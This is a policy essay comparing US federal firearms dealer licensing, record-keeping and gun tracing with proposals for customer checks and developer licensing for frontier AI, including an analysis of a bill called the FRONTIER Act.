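# Federal firearms licensing as a precedent for know-your-customer rules on frontier AI

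## What a customer check for AI would control

US federal law controls the gun trade mainly by regulating sellers. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in firearms needs a federal licence, and licensed dealers may not sell to certain categories of people. Private sellers, who are not in the business, need no licence, according to the campaign group Giffords. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can also be misused. They help software engineers find security flaws and can help criminals find the same ones. Could a government control access to these models in the same way, by licensing the sellers and specifying whom they may not serve?

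AI companies already turn some customers away, but on their own terms. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, cites OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 as a precedent. It describes the present rules as ad hoc, with each company setting its own tiers of access, governments stepping in case by case, and outsiders often unable to see the criteria or appeal against them. For guns, by contrast, Congress sets the categories and anyone can read them.

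Federal policy on AI is less settled. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary scheme under which developers share models with federal evaluators. Koonin notes in a Hoover Institution paper that the order bars any reading of it as authorizing mandatory licensing. But the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, describes the framework that followed in August as voluntary in name only.

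### Why regulate the seller

Legal scholars who study this strategy usually start from Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986). Kraakman asked when the law should penalise someone who could have prevented a wrong but neither committed it nor chiefly benefited from it. He called this gatekeeper liability. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients need their cooperation to commit fraud. An accountant can stop a fraudulent share offering by refusing to sign false accounts, and a law that punishes signing them gives the accountant a reason to refuse.

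It does not always pay. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out the four conditions that Kraakman attached:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that a state could realistically impose on the wrongdoer would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers have too little private reason to prevent it already.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever other suppliers the wrongdoer might turn to.
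4. The law can get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, since a duty to suspect customers damages relations with the honest ones. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, thinks the older theory still gives such people too little weight, because it treats the people being checked as possible wrongdoers and hardly considers their rights.

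Frontier AI seems to meet the condition about deterrence, at least for attackers abroad, who have little reason to fear American prosecution. Private incentives are less clear. A gun dealer earns the same margin on a sale to a dangerous buyer as on any other, and an AI company charges a hacker the same as any other customer. But the company could lose far more than those fees if its model is used in a major attack.

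The main problem with a customer check is that people can bypass it. Just as a barred gun buyer turned away by a dealer can look for a private seller, a user turned away by an AI company can look for an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. In an August 2026 letter released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), senators complained that the administration's unpredictable approach to AI strengthens the incentive to adopt such models from Chinese vendors. They were concerned about the competitiveness of American firms, but criminals can turn to the same models.

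A gun dealer can easily detect barred buyers because the dealer mostly does not have to judge intentions. The dealer requests a background check, a search of government records that shows whether the buyer falls into a barred category. Kraakman calls this kind of gatekeeper a bouncer, who refuses people on some simple test. Kraakman's other gatekeepers are the whistleblower, who reports suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, and the chaperone, who watches over a client through a long relationship. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers could do all three jobs, but chaperoning would take the most work. Zittrain doubted that the operators of online bulletin boards could easily assess the truth of what their users posted, and an AI company has much the same difficulty when it tries to tell a security researcher's request from a criminal's.

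Kraakman's conditions leave out the number of gatekeepers, which affects how well a government can supervise them. A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with few enough firms that rules placed on them reach most users. Gun retail is a poor chokepoint. Everytown's *Regulatory Oversight of the Gun Industry*, from another group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, describes dealers as gatekeepers but counts more than 60,000 of them, and the federal agency responsible inspects only a small number each year. Frontier models come from a handful of developers, which is probably the best reason to expect a customer check to work better for AI than it does in gun shops.

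The usual model for such a check comes from banking. Under a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a bank asks who a customer is before opening an account, verifies the answer, screens the customer against set criteria and keeps the records. It also monitors the account afterwards, because a customer who passes at the start may later move money for somebody else. A gun dealer's role normally ends once the buyer leaves the shop, so an account with an AI company looks more like a bank account than a gun sale. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, would apply the banking standard to companies that rent out computing power.

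### From the chip to the user

AI reaches its users through several firms, and a government could require any of them to check its customers. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes the first steps. A developer needs thousands of specialised chips in one computing cluster. Some developers own their chips, and many rent them through the cloud from companies such as Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The developer then trains a model on the cluster. The model starts as random numbers, and training adjusts them until it can write software or pass the bar exam. The finished numbers are called the model weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model without the developer.

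A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers or a cloud company's and let customers send requests through an API, an interface that lets one program use another. It can also hand over the weights themselves. A user may get access through a reseller, a firm that buys access and sells it on, sometimes as part of its own product. The developer may then know who the reseller is but not who is using the model.

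Writers on AI licensing have proposed controls at most of these points. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) separates licences for hardware, for creating a model and for disseminating it. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Controls that apply only at the last step may come too late, as *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains, because somebody may steal or leak a model before its developer deploys it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide the system more finely, into computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). They treat openness as a matter of degree, so asking a developer only whether a system is open or closed is too crude.

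Licensing AI developers mostly controls who builds AI and does not by itself settle who may use it. A customer check addresses use. Gun law combines the two controls. Because dealers need a licence to trade, the government can require them to run background checks and revoke the licence of any dealer who ignores the requirement. A legislature that licensed AI developers would still have to specify which customers they must refuse, on what evidence, and what they must record.

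### Three forms of access

How much a customer check can achieve depends on what the customer receives. In a draft statute, the policy analyst Dean Ball calls this the "distribution mode" and distinguishes hosted inference, in which the model stays on a server and answers requests, from releases that let people download the weights. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, calls weights widely available when the public can download them. In a third case, between these two, a developer gives the weights to recipients it chooses, such as a cloud company or a government department.

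| | API access | Weights for selected recipients | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the model | The developer or a cloud company | The recipient | Anyone with the hardware |
| Whom the developer can check | Each account holder, at any time | Each recipient, before the handover | Nobody |
| What the developer sees afterwards | The requests | What the recipient agrees to report | Nothing |
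| Whether the developer can end access | Yes, by closing the account | Only if the recipient deletes every copy | No |

API access resembles renting a gun at a shooting range, where the customer fires it under the owner's supervision and leaves without it. Transferring weights to a chosen recipient is more like selling a gun, except that the recipient can pass on a perfect copy and keep the original. Publishing weights is most like posting a design file that anyone with a 3D printer can use to make a gun.

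The law has not always treated more permanent access as more dangerous. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, describes a US export rule of January 2025 that controlled the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks for the time being. Under the rule, a developer could have needed permission to send weights to one foreign firm but not to publish them for anyone to download. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

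Publishing a model's weights also removes the intermediary on whom Kraakman's strategy relies. Zittrain described a similar change in file-sharing in the early 2000s, when newer peer-to-peer programs worked without the central websites and services that a court could shut down. He expected regulators to turn to the software's developers, perhaps asking them to write programs that somebody could recall or modify after users had them. Published weights leave regulators in a similar position. According to the essay *Responsibility follows control*, blocking an open-weight model means preventing the developer from publishing it, while the provider of a closed model could stop offering access.

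### Who has compared AI with guns

Advocates of AI licensing have mostly looked to industries other than firearms. *Frontier AI Regulation* draws on air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. Mark (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, uses the federal regulators of aviation, drugs and nuclear power. Carpenter and Ezell, in *An FDA for AI?*, find several areas where drug approval fits AI badly. Sceptics of licensing also draw parallels. After Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license the most capable systems, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission replied in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024). The essay mainly compares AI licences to broadcasting licences, which in the former chairman's experience enriched incumbents. It also likens freely available models to pirate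 radio.

Most of these precedents test the product or the firm. A drug regulator, for example, assesses whether a medicine is safe enough to sell. Gun law presumes that the product is dangerous and regulates who can buy it. Two of the parallels in the AI literature are closer to gun law. *Frontier AI Regulation* also cites the Federal Select Agent Program, which registers people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and assesses whether they are a security risk. *The AI Driver's Licence* proposes licensing the users of advanced AI much as states license drivers.

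Few published works compare AI with guns, and most of those that do come from opponents of regulation. Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a September 2023 essay, argues that nuclear weapons are safest when few people have them, but guns are safest when many do, because an armed citizen can stop an armed attacker, and that AI is like guns in this respect. This argument requires defence to keep pace with attack. That may happen when one AI system checks another's legal argument, but it is much less clear that a second copy of a model protects anyone from a pathogen that the first helped to make. Open Source Defense's *OSD 384*, a 2026 issue of a gun-rights newsletter, goes further and proposes the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, as the proper framework for making, selling and owning AI.

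Shooting News Weekly's *The Authoritarian Mind* bears more directly on chokepoints. It attacks a campaign for AI licensing and cites 3D-printed guns as proof that controlling the big producers cannot contain a technology for ever. Yet it concedes that a secret AI operation would for now be about as hard to hide as a large illegal gun factory, because data centres are so large and use so much power. It predicts that controls will fail once computing gets cheap enough, but allows that they could work until then. The blog post *AI Licensing and the Thing About Moats* is blunter and lists firearms among the black markets that the US government has failed to manage.

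In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) responds to the slogan that if governments outlaw guns, only outlaws will have them. MacCarthy argues that many countries have banned guns and become safer, and that governments could likewise enforce a ban on dangerous open-weight models against the download site Hugging Face and the big cloud companies. MacCarthy admits that offshore servers are a weak point. Copies that people have already saved and can run on private hardware are another.

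Lawyers have approached the subject through free-speech law. An article in Lawfare compares model weights with computer files for 3D-printed guns, drawing on cases about whether code counts as speech. The existing comparisons therefore concern bans, constitutional rights and files. They barely cover the licensed dealer, who checks a buyer against a list and keeps the record, so a comparison with that part of gun law has to be drawn from the statute and the AI proposals themselves.

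## Licensed gun makers, importers and dealers

Congress passed the Gun Control Act largely to stop strangers buying guns by post. It also wanted to help states with strict gun laws, which people could evade by ordering from laxer states. Dealers had needed a federal licence since 1938, but it cost a dollar and almost anybody could get one. In 1963 Lee Harvey Oswald ordered the rifle used to kill President Kennedy from a Chicago shop under a false name, and the shop had no duty to find out who he was. Bills to restrict mail-order sales stalled for five years, until the assassinations of Martin Luther King and Robert Kennedy in 1968. A first act that June dealt mainly with handguns, and the Gun Control Act extended the restrictions to rifles and shotguns in October.

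### Who gets a licence

The U.S. Code's *Licensing* section requires a licence for anyone in the business of making, importing or dealing in guns, or of making or importing ammunition. A shop that only sells ammunition needs no licence. Collectors can get a cheaper licence that covers only "curios and relics". The Attorney General has delegated running the system to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department. ATF's *Fact Sheet* for fiscal year 2025 counts 127,739 active licences, nearly two-fifths of them held by collectors.

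| Licence | Fee | Active licences, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dealer | $200 for the first three years, then $90 for every three | 46,072 |
| Pawnbroker | Same as a dealer | 5,929 |
| Maker of firearms | $50 a year | 21,367 |
| Importer | $50 a year | 1,678 |
| Maker of ammunition | $10 a year | 1,748 |
| Maker, importer or dealer of destructive devices, such as grenades | $1,000 a year | 961 |
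| Collector | $10 a year | 49,984 |

Licensed makers may also sell to the public, which is one reason why counts of gun dealers vary.

An applicant sends ATF a photograph and fingerprints. Applicants must be at least 21, have premises to trade from, and be eligible to own guns. If the applicant is a company, anyone with the power to direct its management must be eligible too. A person who has wilfully broken the Act, or who lies on the application, cannot have a licence. Applicants certify that they will obey state and local law and that they have told the local police chief about the application. Dealers must promise to have gun locks or other safety devices available wherever they sell to the public.

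ATF has to approve anyone who meets these conditions. It has 60 days to decide, and after that the applicant can ask a court to make it act. ATF refuses very few applicants. In fiscal 2025 it carried out 8,562 application inspections and denied 14 applications, while applicants abandoned or withdrew another 2,201. Congress has also forbidden ATF to turn down otherwise eligible applicants because they do too little business. The licence therefore puts no cap on the number of dealers, and nobody tests whether a dealer can spot a dangerous customer. It gives the government a list of sellers and the power to remove sellers from that list.

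Revoking a licence takes much more work than granting one. In most cases ATF has to show that the dealer broke the law wilfully. It must give written reasons and hold a hearing if the dealer asks for one, in which case the dealer can also have the revocation put on hold. A dealer who loses can go to a federal district court, which considers the case from scratch and may hear new evidence. If a criminal court acquits the dealer, ATF cannot revoke the licence over the same facts. An AI company with the same protections could keep serving customers while it contested a revocation, which would matter a great deal if its licence was being revoked because criminals were using its model.

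### Sales across state lines

The U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* section bans most interstate sales outside the licensed trade. Licensees may not ship a gun to an unlicensed person in another state. Private individuals may not bring home a gun they bought in another state, or sell one to somebody they have reason to think lives in another state. The exceptions include inheritance and short loans for sport. A dealer may also sell a rifle or shotgun, but not a handgun, to a visitor from another state if they meet in person and the sale is legal in both states.

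Someone in Ohio can buy a pistol from a shop in Texas, but the shop has to ship it to a licensed dealer in Ohio, who runs the background check, keeps the records and hands over the pistol. The Texas shop first has to confirm that the Ohio dealer has a licence, which has meant getting a certified copy. ATF's *Licensee "eZ Check" Verification for Transfers* (2026), a rule due to take effect in August 2026, will let the sender look up the licence number on a free website instead. AI companies that sell through resellers also need to check them, and a public register would make it easier to confirm that a reseller is approved.

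The Act has a separate procedure for customers who don't come to the shop. When the law otherwise allows such a sale, the dealer must get a sworn statement that the buyer is eligible, send a copy to the police chief where the buyer lives, and wait at least seven days after receiving proof that the copy was delivered or refused before shipping the gun. Gun dealers seldom need this procedure because most of their customers buy in person. An AI company would need some equivalent for nearly all of its customers, because they are remote.

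### One pistol and its paperwork

Suppose a factory in Connecticut makes a pistol. The maker engraves or casts a serial number on the frame and enters the gun in its acquisition and disposition record, a log of each gun a business takes in and where it goes. The maker then sells the pistol to a wholesaler in Tennessee, who also needs a licence. The maker logs a disposition and the wholesaler logs an acquisition. When the wholesaler sells the pistol to a shop in Ohio, the wholesaler logs a disposition and the shop logs an acquisition.

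At the shop, the buyer fills in a federal sale form, Form 4473, and the dealer checks the buyer's identity document and requests the background check. If the sale goes ahead, the dealer logs it and keeps the form. The maker, the wholesaler and the shop now each have records of part of the pistol's history, and the government has none.

Dealers must report to ATF when they sell two or more handguns to the same unlicensed buyer within five business days, and must report a theft or loss within 48 hours of discovering it. ATF can also demand information from a dealer's records by letter. From 2000 it used such letters to require dealers who had recently sold many crime guns to report on their second-hand stock, but it suspended that programme indefinitely in May 2025, according to Everytown's *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Firearm Records Retention Periods"* (2026).

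### Tracing the pistol from a crime scene

Suppose the police find the pistol after a shooting. They send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, which contacts the maker first. The maker looks up the number and names the wholesaler, the wholesaler names the shop, and the shop finds the form with the buyer's name on it. Each business must answer within 24 hours.

The trace ends with that first buyer. If the buyer later sold the pistol privately, gave it away or lost it to a burglar, no dealer's record will show it, and detectives have to ask. The buyer's name is still often useful, because many guns reach a crime scene soon after they are sold. Among guns that ATF traced to a buyer between 2017 and 2021, police recovered half within about three and a half years of their sale by a shop and about 24 percent within a year, according to the agency's proposed rule *Firearm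 Records Retention Periods* (2026).

Between 2017 and 2023, police submitted almost 3 million guns for tracing, and ATF traced about 78 percent of them to a known purchaser. Everytown cites an ATF count of 65,945 recovered guns that nobody could trace because they were made before the Act required serial numbers.

A dealer who closes without a successor must deliver the shop's records to ATF within 30 days, and ATF scans them. By June 2025 its tracing centre held about 1.3 billion images and was receiving 6.8 million records a month. Staff cannot search the images by a person's name or by the text on the page, but 46 percent of traces in 2023 relied on closed dealers' records. The trace of the rifle fired at Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024 also relied on them.

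An AI company that sells API access could keep a much better record than this, because it can log each use as well as the original sale. If the company publishes the model's weights instead, there is no chain of sellers to question.

### What Congress stopped ATF from doing

Before the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986, federal officers could enter a dealer's premises during business hours and inspect records and stock without a warrant. The Act required a warrant for most inspections. ATF still doesn't need one for a routine inspection of a dealer's records once in any 12 months, or to trace a gun in a criminal investigation. The Act also made it harder to revoke a dealer's license, by requiring that violations be willful and giving dealers the right to a fresh hearing in court.

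The annual limit on inspections makes little practical difference to most dealers. ATF carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025, about one for every nine licensees, excluding collectors. At that rate, a typical dealer might see an inspector once in nine years. ATF's 722 investigators also had to inspect the explosives trade. A regulator of frontier AI would have only a handful of developers to visit, so a similar limit would restrict it.

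The 1986 Act also banned a gun registry by forbidding any new rule that would move dealers' records to a government facility or set up a system for registering guns, owners or sales. Gun owners' groups had long feared that a list of owners would make confiscation possible. Congress added further restrictions through spending laws. From 1979 it barred ATF each year from spending money to centralise dealers' records, and it made the ban permanent in the 2012 budget. Another provision stops ATF from searching closed dealers' records electronically by name, so the tracing centre's enormous archive is awkward to use. ATF also cannot require dealers to count their stock, although a count is an obvious way to find missing guns.

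The federal government does keep a central registry of machine guns, silencers and short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, with the name and address of each holder, under a separate 1934 law (U.S. Code, *Registration of firearms*). So American law has accepted registration for weapons that Congress thought especially dangerous, while ruling it out for ordinary ones. Even this registry has weakened, because the Justice Department said in October 2026 that it would stop broadly enforcing registration for several of these weapons (Williams, 2026, *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*).

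Since the early 2000s, Congress has also used spending laws to restrict access to trace results. ATF may share its trace database with police, prosecutors and security agencies but not with the public. Victims cannot subpoena the data or use it in a civil suit against a dealer. ATF may publish aggregate statistics but must warn that traced guns are not a random sample of crime guns. The warning is fair, since police choose which guns to trace. But the restrictions prevent outsiders from finding out which shops sell the most guns later found at crime scenes. Brady, a gun-control group, sued ATF over this in June 2026 (Diaz 2026, *Gun control group sues ATF over records release*).

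### The end of "zero tolerance"

In 2021 the Biden administration told ATF to be much stricter with dealers. Under this "zero tolerance" policy, ATF would normally revoke the licence of a dealer who wilfully committed any of five serious violations. These included selling without a background check and failing to keep accurate sales records, according to The Trace (2024), a news site that covers gun violence. In fiscal 2022 ATF revoked three times as many licences as the year before, though it carried out a similar number of inspections.

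ATF ended the policy in 2025, under President Trump, and dealers who lost or surrendered a licence because of it may reapply. ATF says the replacement focuses on public safety and on whether a gun can be traced, and gives less weight to immaterial paperwork errors. The change is visible when the 2025 figures are compared with the previous year's in ATF's *Fact Sheet* (2025), although fiscal year 2025 began under the old policy.

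| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 857 | 722 |
| Compliance inspections | 9,696 | 8,472 |
| No violations | 5,207 | 4,604 |
| Warning conference | 214 | 547 |
| Licence surrendered or business closed | 1,488 | 881 |
| Revocation recommended | 195 | 83 |

Inspectors recommended revocation after about 2 percent of inspections in 2024 and 1 percent in 2025. The number of dealers who lose their licences can differ from the number of recommendations. The agency also does not separate dealers who gave up their licences under pressure from those who retired, so the full effect of zero tolerance is hard to measure.

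The gun trade complained that ATF punished clerical mistakes. The Outdoor Wire's *ATF 'Zero-Tolerance' Report Shows Imperative of Trump's Decision to Ditch Policy* argues that inspectors were finding errors that dealers could correct, not wilful lawbreaking. The complaint has some merit, since a busy shop completes thousands of forms and a missing date rarely helps a criminal. But tracing depends on the paperwork. The violation inspectors cited most in 2025, with 40,763 instances, was failure to keep an accurate, complete and timely log of guns. If the shop in Ohio never logged the pistol, the trace stops there. The new policy is sensible if inspectors can tell a harmless slip from a gap that hides a sale, but revocation counts cannot show whether they do, or whether either policy kept guns from criminals.

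### The April 2026 reforms

On 29 April 2026 ATF announced a deregulation package of 32 proposed and final rules, according to *ATF Leaders Pander to Gun Rights Groups at 2026 Conference* (Lickenbrock, 2026). The law firm Wiley summarises the main ones in *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction* (2026). Under several of these rules, dealers could keep their records electronically without special permission, the sale form would become simpler, and sellers who ship guns to customers in their own state could use newer ways of checking photo identity. Another proposal would define "willfully" in licensing cases to require that dealers knew their conduct was unlawful, but not which provision they were breaking. ATF would also repeal parts of a 2024 rule on who counts as a dealer.

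ATF argues in its *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* that clearer rules are easier to defend in court and that none of the proposals changes who may own a gun. It denies that the industry drafted any of them. Lickenbrock, who writes for a site run by Everytown, thinks ATF's leaders have lost interest in enforcing the law against the industry, and cites their appearance at a gun-rights conference in September. Both could be right about different proposals. Electronic records should make tracing faster, and dealers who can type a form are less likely to leave parts of it blank. The fall in revocations and the suspended reports on second-hand guns are better evidence for Lickenbrock's view. Knighton (2026) reported in *Cekada: Midterms Change Nothing for ATF* that ATF's director, Robert Cekada, said after the November midterm elections that they would change nothing at the agency.

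### How long to keep the records

The most disputed proposal concerns old records. The Gun Control Act lets ATF decide how long dealers must keep them. From 1969 dealers had to keep all their records until they closed. ATF cut the period to 20 years in 1985, then returned to indefinite retention in 2022. In May 2026 it proposed a limit of either 20 or 30 years and invited comments until August. The proposal would also require ATF, for the first time, to destroy most closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after receiving them. Makers' and importers' records of the guns they produced or imported would stay permanent, because prosecutors use these records and they rarely identify a private owner.

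ATF argues that old records aren't worth the cost of keeping. Older guns have often changed hands privately, so the first buyer's name is less useful. Records more than 20 years old accounted for 25 percent of successful traces in fiscal 2015 and 11 percent in 2024. Destroying old records would also reassure people who suspect ATF of building a registry. A 2016 federal audit found that the system storing closed dealers' records complied with the ban on centralising records, but that ATF had not always complied elsewhere. Gun Owners of America wants the agency to go further. According to Bearing Arms' *GOA Argues ATF's Record Rules Barely a Good Start* (2026), the group regards long-term storage as effectively a registry.

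Using 2024 figures, ATF estimates that a 20-year retention limit would have made 49,920 successful traces fail, and a 30-year limit 29,377. It could not say how much money dealers would save. Everytown objects that police do not necessarily need old records less because those records account for a smaller share of traces. The number of traces using closed dealers' records over 20 years old rose from 41,652 in 2011 to 50,869 in 2025. Everytown attributes the shift towards newer guns largely to higher gun production and a temporary surge in sales in 2020 and 2021, and expects the shift to reverse. It also points out that a later administration could restore the rule but could not recover records destroyed in the meantime.

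Based on ATF's figures, the two parts of the proposal probably deserve separate answers. In 2024, closed dealers' records more than 20 years old contributed to 48,319 traces. If that count is comparable with the 49,920, almost all the old records that help complete traces are already in ATF's archive. Letting working dealers discard old records did little harm under the earlier 20-year rule. In fiscal 2021, only 1,349 of 528,058 traces failed because a dealer had destroyed the records. Emptying the archive would do most of the damage and save dealers nothing. The losses would probably build up gradually, because an archived record's age would be counted from the date ATF received it, not the date of the sale. As a compromise, Everytown suggests that dealers send their oldest records to ATF for scanning.

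The registry ban and the inspection limit are in the statute and have lasted forty years. Congress left record retention and the penalties for careless dealers largely to the agency, whose zero-tolerance policy lasted four years and whose indefinite-retention rule may not last much longer. If a customer-check law for AI is meant to keep logs of use available when investigators need them, the legislature should probably set the minimum retention period in the law.

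### When makers are liable

The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Victims can still sue over a defective gun, or when a seller supplies someone likely to misuse one. They can also sue a company that knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, if the violation caused the harm. Mexico invoked this last exception against seven American makers, arguing that they had helped rogue dealers to supply the cartels. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers took part in particular illegal sales, and knowing that some dealers broke the law without doing more to stop them did not amount to aiding them. Makers therefore have little legal reason to monitor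 the shops that wholesalers supply, even when gun traces repeatedly lead to the same ones. A legislature that required AI companies to check their customers would likewise have to decide whether a company that sells only to approved resellers should be liable for what the resellers' customers do.

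## The FRONTIER Act and proposals to license AI developers

A gun maker needs a licence from ATF before it can start trading. No federal statute requires AI developers to get a licence before they operate. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, before Washington turned against regulation. In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act*. The bill would require the biggest developers to register and pay for outside inspections, and would let the government suspend a model in an emergency, but developers would still not need permission to operate.

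### Three tiers of developer

The bill covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. It sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier adds duties to those of the tiers below it. The revenue and spending counted toward a tier include those of affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Threshold | Added duties |
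|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model by the time it is available; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; commission a yearly audit; register; send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use |
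| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess its safety measures continuously |

Critical safety incidents include the theft of model weights and the loss of control over a model. The framework deals with catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A risk qualifies only if the model would contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping somebody build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight. Help that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count.

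According to a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, basing the duties on investment spares smaller innovators unnecessary red tape. But a developer must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to reach a higher tier. A laboratory that had spent several billion dollars of investors' money but had nothing to sell yet would stay in the bottom tier, where no framework, audit or registration is required. The bill also lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computing, some dangerous models could fall outside the law altogether.

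### Registration without approval

A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement would list the company's names, offices, contacts and main owners, including anyone with 5 percent or more of a privately held company. The developer would renew the statement every year, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

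The bill gives the Under Secretary no power to refuse a statement or remove a developer from the list, so registration only resembles a licence. A company with a terrible safety record could stay registered as long as it filed and paid. The specific penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least a billion dollars on AI. The Attorney General could also ask a court to order compliance, which a developer would probably fear more than the fine.

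ATF refuses so few applicants for firearms licenses that gun law and the FRONTIER Act differ less at the point of entry than they seem to. But ATF does check whether applicants are eligible. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would learn who owns an AI developer, but nobody would be disqualified from owning one.

### Licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act does require licences for one type of business, the independent verification organisations that would inspect the very large developers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a testing plan that the Under Secretary found adequate.

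A verifier would have access to the developer's unredacted records, staff and systems, and would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or intended to do, and the verifier would then give an opinion on whether that was enough. A negative opinion would not by itself stop the developer from releasing a model. But a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

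The developer would choose and pay its own verifier, as companies do with their financial auditors. There are so few very large developers that losing one as a client would seriously hurt a verifier's business, which gives it a reason to be lenient. To counteract this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to put their doubts in writing. Lawsuits would be a weaker deterrent, because victims could sue a verifier only over death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct.

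Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the auditing provisions in a statement carried by Capitol Releases and asked for further improvements. The approach also means the government does not have to recruit many inspectors quickly. It would still start slowly, because officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers would have a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one got its licence.

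ATF inspectors mainly check whether a business keeps proper records and sells lawfully, and they don't have to weigh a gun's benefits against its dangers. A FRONTIER Act verifier would have to judge whether a developer had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

### Emergency orders

The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. It would apply to developers in every tier and cover training and internal use as well as release.

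The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. In a sufficiently urgent case, the order could come first. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. To continue the restriction, the Secretary would need to make a written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time.

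A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose 45 days of sales under a provisional order that then lapsed, without a federal court ever considering whether the order was justified.

Gun dealers who contest a revocation have much stronger protection than AI developers would have under the FRONTIER Act, including a fresh hearing in court. Under the Act, the model would stay restricted during a challenge unless the court intervened, and the court would consider only whether the order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. This is reasonable if the model could do enormous damage within weeks, but it leaves a great deal to one official's judgement, especially when outsiders cannot yet see the evidence. Breaking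 an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

An order would work best against a model available only through an API. If the developer has published the weights, an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with them. A download site that kept offering the weights after being told of the order might fall into that last group, but a stranger running a saved copy probably would not. Orders also cover modified versions of a model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would stop a developer from relaunching a suspended model under another name, but an unrelated company that had copied the model would still not be bound.

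### Gun makers and AI developers compared

| | Licensed gun maker | AI developer under the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Making guns as a business | The size of a training run, then revenue and spending |
| What it needs to operate | ATF's approval | A filed statement and a fee, if large |
| Who inspects it | ATF | An auditor if large, plus a licensed verifier if very large |
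| What the government can take away | The licence, and with it the business | The use of a particular model, for a limited period |
| Duties after the sale | Keep a record of the buyer and answer trace requests | Report serious incidents |

The government could put a gun maker out of business over its conduct, even if its guns were no more dangerous than other makers'. Under the FRONTIER Act, an AI developer with the same record of carelessness would face fines and court orders, but could keep releasing models until one of them threatened an imminent catastrophe. The Act is stronger over products already released. The Secretary could order a developer to withdraw a model from every customer who uses it through an API, whereas ATF's power over a gun maker does not let it disable pistols the maker has already sold.

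The bill would not require an AI developer to keep customer records, even if the developer could log every request. After an attack, investigators would get an incident report but might have no way to identify the person who had used the model.

### No customer check

The bill's full text does not require a developer to identify its customers or screen them against any criteria. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* does not mention a customer check either.

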